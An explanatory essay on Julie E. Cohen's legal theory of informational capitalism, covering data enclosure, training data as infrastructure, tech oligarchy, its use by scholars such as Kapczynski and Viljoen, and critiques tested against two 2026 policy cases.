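# The influence and criticism of Julie E. Cohen's account of informational capitalism

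## What does Cohen argue, and what makes her account structural?

Julie E. Cohen is a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University who writes about privacy, surveillance, intellectual property and online platforms. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), she set out a theory of how law and the data economy shaped each other. She has since extended it to generative AI and to the personal power of the men who own or run the largest technology companies.

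Cohen's subject is informational capitalism, an economy in which control of information is the main source of profit and power. In *Introduction* (2018), an essay partly adapted from the opening of the book, she argues that people with money and an interest in the outcome can shape both technology and law. They can influence how information technology develops because engineers can configure it in many ways. Legal institutions are open to the same pressure, and Cohen describes them as arenas where interested parties fight over which business practices count as normal and which count as harm. She contrasts this account with two views common in writing about law in this economy. Some writers think networked technology would solve humanity's worst problems if law got out of its way, while others fear that encryption, untraceable money and unaccountable AI will destroy the rule of law. Cohen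 argues that both camps wrongly treat law as fixed and technology as developing in a direction of its own.

Cohen argues that companies and their lawyers used rules about property, contract, secrecy and liability to build the data economy, so law does not lag behind it. In her account, this work also changed the courts and agencies they drew into it.

Cohen's account is structural because it emphasizes laws, institutions and infrastructure more than single firms' misconduct or users' choices. To explain why websites track their visitors, for example, she looks at technical standards, the relevant agency's powers and the uses of contract before any one company's bad behaviour. She does not argue that these structures produce outcomes automatically. The legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the book for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, credited her with avoiding both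 technological and economic determinism.

Cohen takes the term "informational capitalism" from the Spanish sociologist Manuel Castells. In *The Rise of the Network Society* (1996), Castells distinguished capitalism, which is production for profit, from the technical basis on which a society produces. That basis used to be industrial and is now increasingly informational, while the pursuit of profit continues.

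She draws more heavily on the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that industrial capitalism needed markets in labour, land and money, none of which had originally been produced for sale, and that governments had to create those markets by law. People whose lives the markets disrupted then pushed back, for example through unions and factory legislation. Polanyi called this a countermovement, and Cohen uses the word in the title of her last chapter.

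In *Law for the Platform Economy* (2017), Cohen identifies three changes that play the corresponding part today. Firms turn intangible things into property. They convert the old factors of production into data, so that a worker's shift or a plot of land becomes a set of records that software can sort and price. They also move buying and selling onto platforms. In her view, platforms replace markets rather than join them, because the company that runs the platform sets the terms on which everyone else trades.

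### How companies come to control data that nobody owns

Cohen works through the clearest case in *The Biopolitical Public Domain* (2018), an article that shares its title with the book's second chapter. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a researcher at the browser company Netscape, wrote a protocol that let a website place a small piece of code, a cookie, in a visitor's browser. Online shops could use cookies to track what a customer had put in the shopping cart. A cookie could also stay in the browser and identify the same person on a later visit. Until then, a company that wanted fresh data for a customer profile needed a relationship with the customer, as a credit card issuer has. Cookies let anyone with a server collect that data, including advertising companies the shopper had never heard of.

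Several bodies could have stopped this. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet technical standards, formed a working group in 1995 and spotted the privacy problem early. Technology companies wanted a minimal standard, advertisers wanted to protect a promising business, and while the group argued, the minimal version became normal practice. Bills to restrict tracking software died in committee in three successive sessions of Congress, amid strong lobbying by the advertising industry. That left the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which had general power over unfair and deceptive practices. In practice its rule became notice and consent, under which a company publishes a privacy policy and has to keep to it.

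Companies were therefore free to take the shopper's data, but that alone gave them little to sell, because rivals could take it too. Repeated efforts during the twentieth century to make data property by statute had little success. Cohen shows how companies come close to owning data by other means. They keep their databases secret, and trade secrecy law lets them sue a competitor who obtains the contents improperly. They share data with business customers only under contracts that restrict its use, and they can sue for breach. They also run the servers and protocols through which any access has to pass. This is less than full property, because a competitor may still gather the same facts independently, but one without the shop, the app or the advertising network can seldom do so. Cohen calls the process enclosure, the old word for fencing off common land.

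The companies then process shoppers' records into what Cohen calls data doubles, profiles that predict behaviour. They mostly sell these profiles in batches, much as traders buy and sell commodity futures, rather than selling individual records. The business still works if a profile is quite wrong about one shopper, as long as the batch as a whole brings in more sales. Companies advertise the methods behind these products as "proprietary" or even "patented", which supports their claim to have created value from raw material.

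Cohen finds the same division of rights in a well-known California case. A doctor at the University of California treated John Moore for leukaemia, and Moore's cancerous spleen became the source of a patented cell line. In 1990 the state's Supreme Court held that Moore had no property in the removed tissue. Like the shopper, he had a right to be asked, and he could sue over the failure to obtain his informed consent. The court took for granted that researchers could hold patents on what they made from such tissue.

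The "biopolitical public domain" is Cohen's name for this treatment of personal data, in law and in practice, as raw material that firms are free to take. In copyright, the public domain is the stock of works and ideas that anyone may use. The phrase has an older use in American history, for land that the government claimed and parcelled out to settlers although people already lived there. Cohen intends both meanings. In each case, those who take the resource assume that it is abundant and that nobody has a prior claim to it. They also owe nothing to other users, whereas the members of a commons, such as a shared pasture, have duties to one another. "Biopolitical" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault and refers to power exercised over whole populations by describing and managing them.

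Companies design their menus, forms and sensors to draw out the facts they can use, so the data is less raw than they suggest. Consent does little to limit what they take. Once phones and household devices collect data continuously, Cohen argues, a person consents merely by entering the market.

Cohen's explanation is structural because the outcome did not depend on one company's plan, and hardly anyone in this history had to break the law. Montulli's protocol, for example, solved a real problem for online shops. Cohen differs here from Shoshana Zuboff, whose rival theory of surveillance capitalism gives legal entitlements a smaller role.

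In the second half of the book, Cohen examines how the new economy has changed legal institutions. Her chapter on courts concerns harms that are slight or hard to prove for each person but that millions of people share. US judges have dismissed many privacy suits for lack of a concrete injury and have enforced small print that sends customers to private arbitration, and the class actions that survive tend to end in settlements. Cohen calls the chapter "The End(s) of Judicial Process", a pun on the purpose of the process and its demise. Regulators face a related difficulty. In *The Surveillance-Innovation Complex* (2014), she had already observed that the regulatory state got its structure and substance from the problems of the industrial era. Such an agency can set a price or inspect a factory, but a platform spans several markets at once, and its harm may show up only across a whole population.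 Agencies have fallen back on disclosure and user choice, and in Cohen's view they have also accepted the industry's portrayal of privacy and innovation as opposites to be balanced. Later chapters follow similar changes in technical standards bodies and in fundamental rights.

### Training data as infrastructure

In the book, Cohen describes how companies process personal data to predict and steer what people do. With generative AI, the same online environment also produces the very large datasets that developers use to train AI models. In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), Cohen argues that these datasets are coming to function as infrastructure, much like roads and power grids.

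Following a 1996 article by Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, Cohen holds that infrastructure makes some activities easy and others hard, and that people who rely on it stop noticing it until it breaks down. A dataset can become infrastructure if it is big enough and enough activity depends on it. She calls such a dataset, together with the arrangements for collecting, storing and exchanging the data, a datastructure. It can give its owner more reach than a physical network would. A road's owner controls only the traffic on it, but a company with mapping and location data can reroute people across a whole city and steer them towards some destinations and away from others.

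Cohen's explanation of what goes wrong in AI models starts much earlier in the process, with software developer kits. Platform companies give these packages of ready-made code to website and app developers, who use them to add a map, a login button or advertisements. The kits also send data about the app's users back to the platform, which adds it to its profiles of those users and uses the profiles to choose what to show them next.

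Platform companies built these systems to identify content that holds attention and spreads. The systems show people more of it, which prompts more of the same, and a few posts reach vastly more people than the rest. Paid promotion reinforces this pattern by directing banner advertisements, sponsored articles, influencers' reviews and political campaigns to the audiences most likely to respond. AI models now produce a growing share of the material.

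Developers then collect the result as training data. They guard the details closely, but Cohen cites press investigations and other reports that point to YouTube, Reddit, Facebook, Instagram, X and similar sites, alongside more carefully edited sources. In her account, the behavioural data reaches the model mostly indirectly, because it affects what people post and what others see, and the posts become training material. A human reader who comes across an advertisement or a rant can usually recognise and discount it. Training uses only tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text, and the patterns in which they recur, without the context a reader would have. Platforms produced many of those patterns in the pursuit of attention and sales.

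Cohen identifies two faults in the output of AI models. She uses "simulation" for a model presenting invented information as fact, avoiding the usual term, "hallucination", because it suggests that the model can see and understand. She calls amoral or antisocial output "sociopathy" rather than "misalignment", which she thinks makes a social problem sound like a technical one. She argues that neither fault should be surprising if platforms reward conspiracy theories and confident pronouncements, which encourages confident inventions with citations to works that do not exist, and if the training data includes hate propaganda, which leads to fluent arguments about racial "replacement".

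Cohen applies the same reasoning to output that people admire. A colleague told her he was impressed that ChatGPT could produce a good role-playing game about Supreme Court cases. She thought this was logical, given how much gaming culture, gamified marketing and punditry about the court is online.

Cohen argues from mechanism and example; she ran no experiment for the article and does not compare models with different training data. She grants that models of this kind will always invent things occasionally, but claims that data from systems built for engagement makes the problem far worse. If she is right, adjustments to a finished model come too late to address the cause. Public utility regulation, which some legal scholars recommend for AI, would not address it either, because it mainly governs access to a service and leaves the choice of inputs to the provider.

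### From structures to owners

Most actors in the account so far are types, such as advertisers, data brokers and platforms. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen names individuals, including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Peter Thiel and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. She complains that theories of power in the digital world do not systematically account for extreme personal wealth and what its holders do to protect it. She includes her own 2019 book among the works she cites from that debate.

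Cohen starts from the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who in *Oligarchy* (2011) defined oligarchs by how they use wealth. Capitalists use it economically, which has political effects, while oligarchs use it politically, above all to defend the wealth itself. Winters distinguished four types of oligarchy. Warlords each use force for themselves, while the members of a ruling oligarchy govern together through institutions. In a sultanistic oligarchy, one ruler holds the coercive power and protects the fortunes of the rest. Civil oligarchs give up coercive power to a legal system that secures their property and income.

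Cohen thinks Winters's category of civil oligarchs leaves out a good deal about the technology owners. Very rich people now not only defend their wealth but also multiply it through investments closed to almost everyone else. She counts over $2 trillion in hedge funds, start-up investment and private equity. The technology owners also have a kind of power that civil oligarchs lack, which comes partly from corporate law and partly from infrastructure.

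The corporate law part of Cohen's account mostly concerns shareholder votes. Many technology companies have gone public with two classes of shares. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a tenth of the shares has 100 votes for every 90 held by the other shareholders, and cannot be outvoted. Lawyers first developed the arrangement for closely held firms in fields such as publishing, and companies took it up in the 1980s as a defence against hostile takeovers. It has since kept Google, Facebook and Palantir under their founders' control. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon relied instead on their founders' large shareholdings, and Cohen treats Apple and OpenAI as exceptions to the pattern of founder control.

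Companies that sell shares to the public traditionally accept more accountability in exchange for greater size. Cohen argues that these founders got the size without the accountability, and that corporate choices "are personal choices". Shareholders cannot remove the founders, and when a regulator fines the company, US law seldom makes its officers pay.

Those choices affect everyone else because of the infrastructure. The same few companies store data for governments and universities, and their systems influence what billions of users buy and which news they see. Those users have no practical way to avoid these systems. Cohen concludes that tech oligarchy, her name for this personal power to set the rules, is a hybrid of Winters's types. The owners file corporate disclosures and pay taxes, "after a fashion", like civil oligarchs, but they rule their companies like sultans. They occasionally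 act together, as ruling oligarchs do, for instance in joint efforts to remove the worst content from their platforms.

Cohen points out that they talk about deregulation while depending on government for much of their income, so they have reason to keep the state rich and to change who directs it. She interprets their cryptocurrency ventures this way, along with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project associated with Musk. She sees space colonies and artificial general intelligence as part of the same attempt by a few men to decide humanity's future.

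The move from impersonal structures to named people is in one respect smaller than it looks, because law creates the personal power too. It does so through a share structure that corporate lawyers adapted for the purpose and liability rules that predate such companies. But while the identity of the advertiser didn't matter in the story of the cookie, the explanation in the 2025 article has to include what Zuckerberg or Musk happens to believe, because nobody inside the company can overrule him.

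## How have other scholars used her ideas?

Citations are weak evidence of influence in legal scholarship, where one article may have several hundred footnotes. An author can cite Cohen for a definition, or thank her for comments on a draft, without using any of her arguments. Using one of her concepts to reach a conclusion she had not reached is stronger evidence. The clearest example is Amy Kapczynski's *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020), a long review in the Yale Law Journal. Kapczynski, a law professor at Yale, compared *Between Truth and Power* with Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), preferred Cohen's book, and built on it to make her own argument about democracy.

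### The comparison with Zuboff

Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, uses "surveillance capitalism" for business models that turn human experience into data for predicting and shaping behaviour. Her main example is Google, which at first used records of people's searches to improve its search results. In her account, the company discovered in 2002 that these records could also predict which advertisements a person would click. Better predictions brought in more money but required more data, so Google and other companies looked for it in phones, thermostats and television sets. Zuboff fears above all that these firms will move from predicting behaviour to controlling it. She points to Pokémon Go, a phone game whose players walked around real towns to catch imaginary creatures and sometimes ended up at shops that had paid to be destinations.

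Kapczynski admires Zuboff's description of the business but doubts that the control works as well as the firms' executives claim. She cites a prominent 2017 study of advertisements matched to people's personalities, which produced roughly one extra purchase for every 7,700 people targeted. Other researchers thought even that estimate was too high. Still, she does not dismiss the danger, because there were few studies and the techniques would improve. The study was also done before companies had chatbots that could hold a conversation with each customer.

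Kapczynski's larger complaint is about what Zuboff leaves out. Amazon can do a lot of harm without controlling anybody's mind. It has power over its workers and over the merchants on its marketplace, where it watches what they sell and tries to outcompete them. Google and Facebook together took 63 per cent of online advertising spending in 2017. She also thinks firms want personal data largely to work out the most each customer will pay. Zuboff acknowledges monopoly and Apple's treatment of its workers as problems, but gives them little space and holds up Apple as a model of a better capitalism. Cohen's broader category can include all these problems. If trade has to pass through a platform, its owner can overcharge and exclude people as well as watch them.

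Kapczynski also objects to Zuboff's habit of writing about what surveillance does to "us". She expects some of the worst effects to fall on disabled people who lose support because of an automated decision, or on defendants assessed by flawed bail algorithms, much more than on suburban teenagers who spend too long on Instagram.

For Cohen's account, though, the most important disagreement is about law. Zuboff claims at several points that surveillance capitalism depends on "lawlessness", and compares Google to British capitalists in distant colonies. Her claim is understandable, since nobody owns data and Google could take it without breaking a property rule. Kapczynski replies that a rule letting the first comer seize something is also a legal rule, a point familiar since the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's work in the 1910s.

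This matters in practice because, if the firms already depend on trade secrecy, contract and immunity from lawsuits, a legislature can weaken them by changing those rules. It would need to bring the firms under the law only if they really operated outside it. Zuboff does discuss free speech doctrine and Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, so the two books differ here partly in emphasis. But Kapczynski is right that a reader who wants to know which laws to change would learn much more from Cohen.

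Cohen herself was kinder to Zuboff, calling her book "both a descriptive tour de force and a theoretical triumph" in *Surveillance Capitalism as Legal Entrepreneurship* (2019). But she thought, in words that Kapczynski quotes, that the relationship between surveillance capitalism and law was "far more complex and far more productive" than Zuboff's talk of lawlessness suggested. Cohen saw surveillance capitalist firms as entrepreneurs in law as well as in technology, who try to shape the rules that will later apply to them.

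Some readers have used Cohen's and Zuboff's theories together. In *Reclaiming the Right to Future Tense*, a favourable review of Zuboff for the LPE Blog, University of Colorado law professor Scott Skinner-Thompson identified the "raw material" in Zuboff's theory with the pool of data that Cohen had called the biopolitical public domain. He also described some of the law that helps firms take this data, such as unreadable contracts and the doctrine that people lose protection for information once they expose it to anyone else. But he mentions Cohen in only one sentence and defends Zuboff's theory, so I would count this as an apt citation and not much more.

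### Protecting the data economy from voters

The blog's initials stand for law and political economy, a movement in legal scholarship that studies how law creates and distributes economic power. Kapczynski belongs to this movement and places Cohen's book in it. She calls the book the most "panoptic" account available of law's role in private power in the digital age, but also an extremely dense one. She begins by adding some history that Cohen left out.

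Contract and trade secrecy law both had to change before companies could use them to control data. Courts had to accept that a customer could agree to a contract by clicking a button. Trade secrecy had to cover much more than it once had. An influential 1939 summary of US law limited trade secrets to information in continuous use in a business. A model statute of 1979 dropped that condition, and Congress added a federal trade secrets law in 2016.

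She also reads the case of John Moore, the patient who had no property in his own cells, alongside *Nader v. General Motors* (1970). In *Nader*, New York's highest court held that a company does not intrude on a person's privacy merely by gathering public information about them. After that ruling, privacy law also did little to help people whose data was already public.

Kapczynski's main addition is encasement, the legal protection of markets and private power from change by democratic majorities. She takes the term from the historian Quinn Slobodian, who studied a group of economists in Geneva who wanted the state to shield markets from popular interference rather than leave them alone. Cohen explains how law helped companies become powerful, and Kapczynski asks why a later legislature might struggle to take that power back. She looks for the answer in three areas of law that Cohen mentions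 only briefly.

The US government must pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets could count as property for this purpose. It required compensation where the government had expressly promised to keep a company's data secret and then made it public. In 2002, a federal appeals court went further and struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state every ingredient in their cigarettes. The law allowed officials to publish the lists if they found that this could benefit public health.

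Companies have since used similar arguments against disclosing the chemicals in fracking fluid, the workings of voting machines and the prices of medicines. Kapczynski expects Google, Facebook and Palantir to do the same for their data and algorithms. A company could then claim its records about millions of people as property as soon as a regulator asked to see them, even though Moore could not claim his own cells as property.

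Freedom of speech gives companies another defence. In 2003 a federal court rejected a website's complaint that Google had maliciously lowered its ranking in search results. The court regarded the rankings as Google's opinions, which the First Amendment protects. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to help it break into a suspect's iPhone after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino. Apple argued that an order to write the necessary code would compel it to speak, and the FBI dropped the request before a court ruled.

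Kapczynski thinks treating all code as speech leads to absurdity. Volkswagen, which secretly designed diesel cars to exceed emissions limits, could then object on constitutional grounds if the government told it to write a software fix. She would reserve constitutional protection for expression that helps people govern themselves, which rules out the program in a car's antilock brakes. She concedes that search rankings are a closer case.

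Cohen was a lead author of a brief by law professors in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another case about whether software is speech. The professors argued that a ban on software for getting round copy protection violated the First Amendment. Kapczynski had moved in the same circles, among scholars who wanted a free and open internet and saw copyright as the main obstacle. She now thinks their ideas helped platforms consolidate power, or at least did too little to stop them, and she includes herself in the criticism.

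The last form of encasement is international. A government that signs a trade agreement restricts what later governments can do without breaking it. Canada and many other countries have required companies to store some sensitive records, such as health data, on local servers, so that local law can reach them more easily. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which replaced NAFTA, forbids such requirements. It also bars the three countries from restricting cross-border transfers of personal information, except through measures necessary to a legitimate public policy.

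In most of Kapczynski's examples, legal protection makes regulation harder but not impossible. A government can still take property if it pays. Courts that regard software as speech have applied intermediate scrutiny to laws about it, a test that many laws pass. Several of her examples are arguments that companies have made and no court has accepted. Even so, a small state that faces a lawsuit from Google may well decide not to regulate. Kapczynski's point also improves Cohen's account, because it helps to explain why legal arrangements that people made, and could in principle remake, have lasted so long.

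### One person's data and everybody else's

American legislators have tried to change some of these arrangements. They introduced nine proposals for a comprehensive privacy law in Congress between 2018 and 2020, and 42 bills in 28 states, according to a Jotwell review of an early draft of Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). Viljoen argued that the usual approach to privacy law is mistaken because the most powerful technology companies collect data about one person mainly to learn about others like that person. A law that gives each of us rights over our own data would therefore, in her view, miss much of the harm and much of the benefit.

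She explains this with an invented case. Adam, who regrets his past as a gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the website, trains image-recognition software on the photographs and supplies the software to the police, who detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam shared his photographs willingly and approves of how the police used them. Stronger privacy rights for Adam would not help Ben, who has no rights over Adam's photographs.

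Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo horizontal. US privacy law deals almost entirely with vertical relations, and so do the two main kinds of reform. Some reformers would give people a property right in their data, so that they could sell it. Others treat data as an extension of the person and would strengthen the right to refuse to share it. Neither reform would have kept Ben out of custody, because Adam was happy to share his data.

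In a second example, a private water company records every time someone in a household fills a kettle or brushes their teeth, and uses the data to raise prices at busy times and to sell insights to insurers and employers. A public water authority in a dry region collects the same data to plan for droughts and share out water fairly. Under a system of individual rights, whether each practice is acceptable depends only on whether households consent.

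Viljoen thinks the important differences are the purpose and who decides it. A resident she calls Cate fears that the authority will use the data to cut her supply. Cate gains nothing by withholding her own records, because the authority can work out her habits from similar households nearby. She needs a say in what it does with everybody's data. Viljoen calls this approach "data as a democratic medium", meaning that public and collective institutions should decide which data to collect and for what purpose.

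The two examples support different conclusions about democratic control. The police who detained Ben also work for a public authority, so democratic control did not protect him. Viljoen replies in part that most American scandals over police technology involve private companies selling surveillance products, and she expects constitutional limits, as well as elections, to restrain public bodies. She also wants institutions that give special weight to some minority interests. But a majority may be content for the police to use a tattoo database, and much depends on how well the constitutional limits work.

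Viljoen draws a good deal on Cohen, mostly to describe the economy. She cites Cohen for the claims that firms have come to own data in practice though not in law, and that data has become a fourth factor of production beside land, labour and money. Her working definition of data about people also borrows Cohen's words, and her premise that companies care more about populations than about individuals is close to Cohen's description of profiles sold in batches. She credits the term "data relations", however, to the media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias.

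Viljoen disagrees with Cohen about why the data economy is wrong. In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), Cohen argued that people need privacy to develop as selves and as citizens, and that society as a whole benefits when they have it. Viljoen agrees about the social benefit but thinks the argument still rests on individual autonomy. She wants the law to give inequality the same standing as harm to autonomy. In her view, what happened to Ben is unjust because it helps one group to dominate another, regardless of how it affects anyone's inner life. She is criticizing the 2013 article, and she quotes a passage from the 2019 book in which Cohen herself warns of "profound collective harm".

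Viljoen's substantive citations show that she drew much of her starting economic description from Cohen, though the relational theory is Viljoen's own. Viljoen also thanks Cohen for comments, along with 28 other people, but that alone would show contact rather than influence.

Use of the phrase "informational capitalism" does not by itself prove Cohen's influence, because Castells had used it long before her. The scholars who have done most with her book form a fairly small circle. Viljoen thanks both Kapczynski and Cohen, and one of Kapczynski's footnotes cites an email from Cohen. The book was also reviewed in other fields. Patricia Aufderheide, in *Julie E. Cohen, Between Truth and Power*, reviewed it for a communication journal and thought it unique in its detail about how law helped powerful information companies. Fleur Johns (2021), in *Drowning, Rescuing, and the Law in Between*, reviewed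 it for the European Journal of Sociology. These reviews show attention from outside the circle, but they are weaker evidence of influence than Kapczynski's or Viljoen's use of the book.

### AI governance

With the rise of AI, the discussion has moved from Cohen's 2019 book to her later work on the owners of technology companies. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone reviewed *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* for Jotwell in January 2026. In the review, *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, he takes from Cohen the idea that these owners dodge regulation, remake the government bodies that might regulate them, and move rule-making into private hands. He thinks this makes them different from nineteenth-century industrialists, who controlled the economy. Other people now need the owners' infrastructure to speak and trade, and governments sometimes need it to govern.

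Cofone applies this most directly to AI policy. He argues that the technical measures regulators favor, such as tests of what a model can do, watermarks on its output and fixed tiers of risk, cannot substitute for confronting the private control of essential infrastructure. His example is AI research, which needs computing power that few firms can afford. Those firms therefore influence which questions scientists ask, and trade secrecy affects what they can publish. He also criticizes longtermism, the view that we should give great moral weight to the far future, for lending moral support to the concentration of control today.

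Like Viljoen, he concludes that individual consent is too limited a tool for privacy law, though he argues from the concentration of power rather than from her tattoo example. He ends by claiming that people who debate only AI safety, content moderation or users' control of their data "will keep missing the center of gravity".

The review is limited evidence of Cohen's influence because contributors to Jotwell, subtitled "The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)", choose work they admire. Cofone recommends a way to look at AI regulation but does not show that a particular AI law failed for the reasons Cohen gives. It is too early to know how many people who work on AI regulation will adopt his approach.

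The word "alone" also matters to his claim because it leaves room for testing models to be useful. His case would be weak if he called testing useless. A test may show that a model gives dangerous instructions, but someone must then have the power to stop the company from releasing it. In a founder-controlled company, that person is the founder, unless the law gives the power to someone else.

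## Does the account explain too much and prescribe too little?

Cohen's account is most open to objection on whether the law can give that power to anyone else. A reader who accepts her history of companies reshaping law and regulators may wonder why the next attempt at reform would end differently.

The first part of the objection is that if law, markets and technology all reinforce one another, any event seems to confirm the account. If a bill fails, industry has blocked it; if a weak law passes, industry has captured it; and if a strict law passes, industry will soon find a way round it. The second part is that if the same structures also produce the habits and institutions of potential opponents, nobody seems able to change anything. These are separate problems, because a very bleak theory can still make clear what would prove it wrong.

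Cohen's texts are open to this objection, but the reviewers Patricia Aufderheide and Mireille Hildebrandt do not make it in this form. Aufderheide (2019) comes closer. "Where's the double movement? Not here," she writes, looking for a countermovement like Polanyi's. She thinks people still have political options, a point she takes from the sociologist Paul Starr's essay on Zuboff. She also sees weaknesses in the systems of power, such as patchy censorship in China, the slow development of deep learning and badly matched online advertisements. Deep learning soon sped up, but her general point holds because a company's power over people depends on systems that often work badly. Her complaint is about Cohen's emphasis, and she does not claim that no evidence could count against the book.

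Hildebrandt, who credited the book with avoiding determinism, reads it in her Jotwell review as a call for lawyers to act. If legal entitlements make markets, lawmakers can make them differently, with different results for equality and freedom. Other reviewers have linked the book to other work on law and private power. Dorca and Schmidt (2020) reviewed it together with *The Code of Capital*, Katharina Pistor's book on how law creates wealth and inequality. The notes to Johns's review cite Robert Hale's 1923 article on coercion in a supposedly non-coercive state, as well as Foucault and Polanyi.

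In the 2018 essay, Cohen describes legal institutions as arenas and says their form and function "are not preordained", but two of her later phrases sound much more fatalistic.

In the 2026 article, Cohen calls the faults of AI models "infrastructurally overdetermined", by which she means that present arrangements reliably produce them, not that the arrangements can't be changed. In the same sentence she ties the faults to "a political economy organized around attention and extraction", and two pages earlier she writes that systems built differently would yield different data. In the strict sense of the word, an overdetermined outcome has more causes than it needs, so removing one makes no difference. That sense would defeat her own proposals, because limits on a few kinds of training data would leave plenty of other causes in place.

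Her use of examples is harder to defend. Over three pages, she tells readers four times that they "should not be surprised" by what models produce, and her explanation covers a clever role-playing game as easily as a racist tirade. It can fit any output after the fact, but she has not yet shown that it can predict one. She does make one risky prediction about these faults. With the datasets as they are, she writes, bigger models and more data are "virtually certain to make those problems worse", whereas some enthusiasts for faster AI development expect them to be the cure. Researchers could check her prediction by measuring how often successive models invent facts.

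The other phrase comes from the 2025 article, where Cohen describes the power of tech oligarchs as "largely impervious" to the traditional tools of economic regulation. After earlier economic upheavals, she argues, governments passed new rules and corporations more or less accepted them, because their leaders saw that the rules kept a common enterprise stable. She considers the tech oligarchs more volatile. They have defied regulators' orders, complied for show and rallied their users against bills, and many of them regard regulation as a threat to humanity's future.

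Somebody could test this by checking whether founder-controlled companies obey costly laws less often than other companies of their size. But Cohen deals only briefly with the counterexamples she mentions. US law seldom holds executives personally responsible for a company's violations, and in a footnote she writes that "two notable exceptions prove the rule". The first is a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission that required Zuckerberg to certify Facebook's compliance every quarter. The second is a 2023 order that imposed data security duties on both Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive. Cohen has a reason to discount the Facebook settlement, since the commission later alleged that the company had repeatedly violated it. The Drizly order is harder to discount because it shows that the agency can bind a named executive when it decides to, although Drizly's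 chief had far less power than Zuckerberg.

She also warns that the owners' automated systems will make serious resistance harder to organize and eventually stop it from emerging. Yet she concludes that it "may not be too late", so she does leave a little room for resistance, contrary to the charge that she leaves none. It is fair to complain that she rarely explains what would count against her account.

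### Two cases from 2026

Two events of 2026 provide a rough test of Cohen's account. She discusses neither in her articles, so the application of her ideas to them is not her own.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay seems to fit Cohen's account, because the EU softened the rules before companies had to obey them. But the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, from December 2026. A theory of steady capture by industry would not predict a new ban in the same law. One could add that the ban barely affects the largest companies, but with enough such additions the theory would fit any outcome.

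A test would need to establish who asked for the delay and why officials agreed to it. Evidence that companies lobbied for it and lawmakers repeated their arguments would support Cohen. If officials agreed because the technical standards companies needed were not ready, that would seem to count against her, except that one chapter of her book concerns corporate influence on standards bodies. She may be right about that influence too, but someone has to show that it contributed to this delay. The delay matters less to her 2026 article because her criticism there does not depend on when the duties begin. She thinks the Act neglects the risks from training data by sorting AI systems largely by how people use them.

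In the other case, a government prevailed over a leading AI company. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld, by two votes to one, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, as a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, published by The Next Web in October, reports that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and that the government refused any restrictions. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional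 retaliation for the company's speech.

The ruling does not refute Cohen, because a security designation is not a traditional tool of economic regulation, and the government used it against a company that wanted limits on what the government could do. But the ruling does show that a state can have a good deal of power over a technology company when it wants to use that power. The disagreement between the courts also fits Cohen's 2018 picture of law as an arena better than her 2025 picture of owners whom the law can hardly reach. A defender of the later picture might reply that governments treat friendly owners more gently, and Cohen does describe close ties between technology leaders and the Trump administration. That reply may well be right, but showing it would require comparing several companies.

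### Why public utility regulation is not enough

Aufderheide's second complaint is about remedies. In the book, Cohen looks to social movements that demand collective rights, but "leaves the specifics vague" and is careful to add that any countermovement will be compromised. Aufderheide suspects Cohen was protecting herself against the charge of naivety, which people in Washington make readily. Aufderheide prefers Nicolas Suzor's *Lawless* (2019), which sets out an agenda for holding platforms to constitutional standards.

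Hildebrandt also wants more than Cohen offers, though she presents her proposal as an addition to the book. In the Jotwell review, she argues that reformers should redesign the technology as well as the institutions around it. Her example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which requires organizations to build data protection into their computing systems, whatever their intentions.

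The 2025 article does little to answer these complaints. In its conclusion, Cohen writes that effective interventions "will need to be invented", or perhaps rediscovered in the history of other times and places. She expects strong resistance to them and no decisive popular support. She offers much more in the 2026 article, beginning with a remedy that other scholars in law and political economy already recommend.

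Public utility regulation in the United States traditionally controls what an electricity company may charge and requires it to serve customers on fair terms. Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, among others, would adapt such rules, along with antimonopoly law, to AI so that smaller developers could get computing power and training data that a few dominant companies now control. Cohen calls measures to widen access "surely good ideas", but electricity regulation illustrates her objection about inputs. A company can serve every household at a fair price and still burn coal, and limits on pollution from American power plants came from separate laws, such as the Clean Air Act. Similarly, an access rule for AI could let every start-up train on the same dataset on fair terms, even if the data is bad.

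Cohen draws another lesson from energy and water regulation. Older rules secured a steady supply of cheap inputs, and the companies that benefited are now among the loudest opponents of cleaner power and water conservation. AI regulators could make a similar mistake if they widen access to computing power without considering what kind they are encouraging, which may deepen everyone's dependence on enormous data centres.

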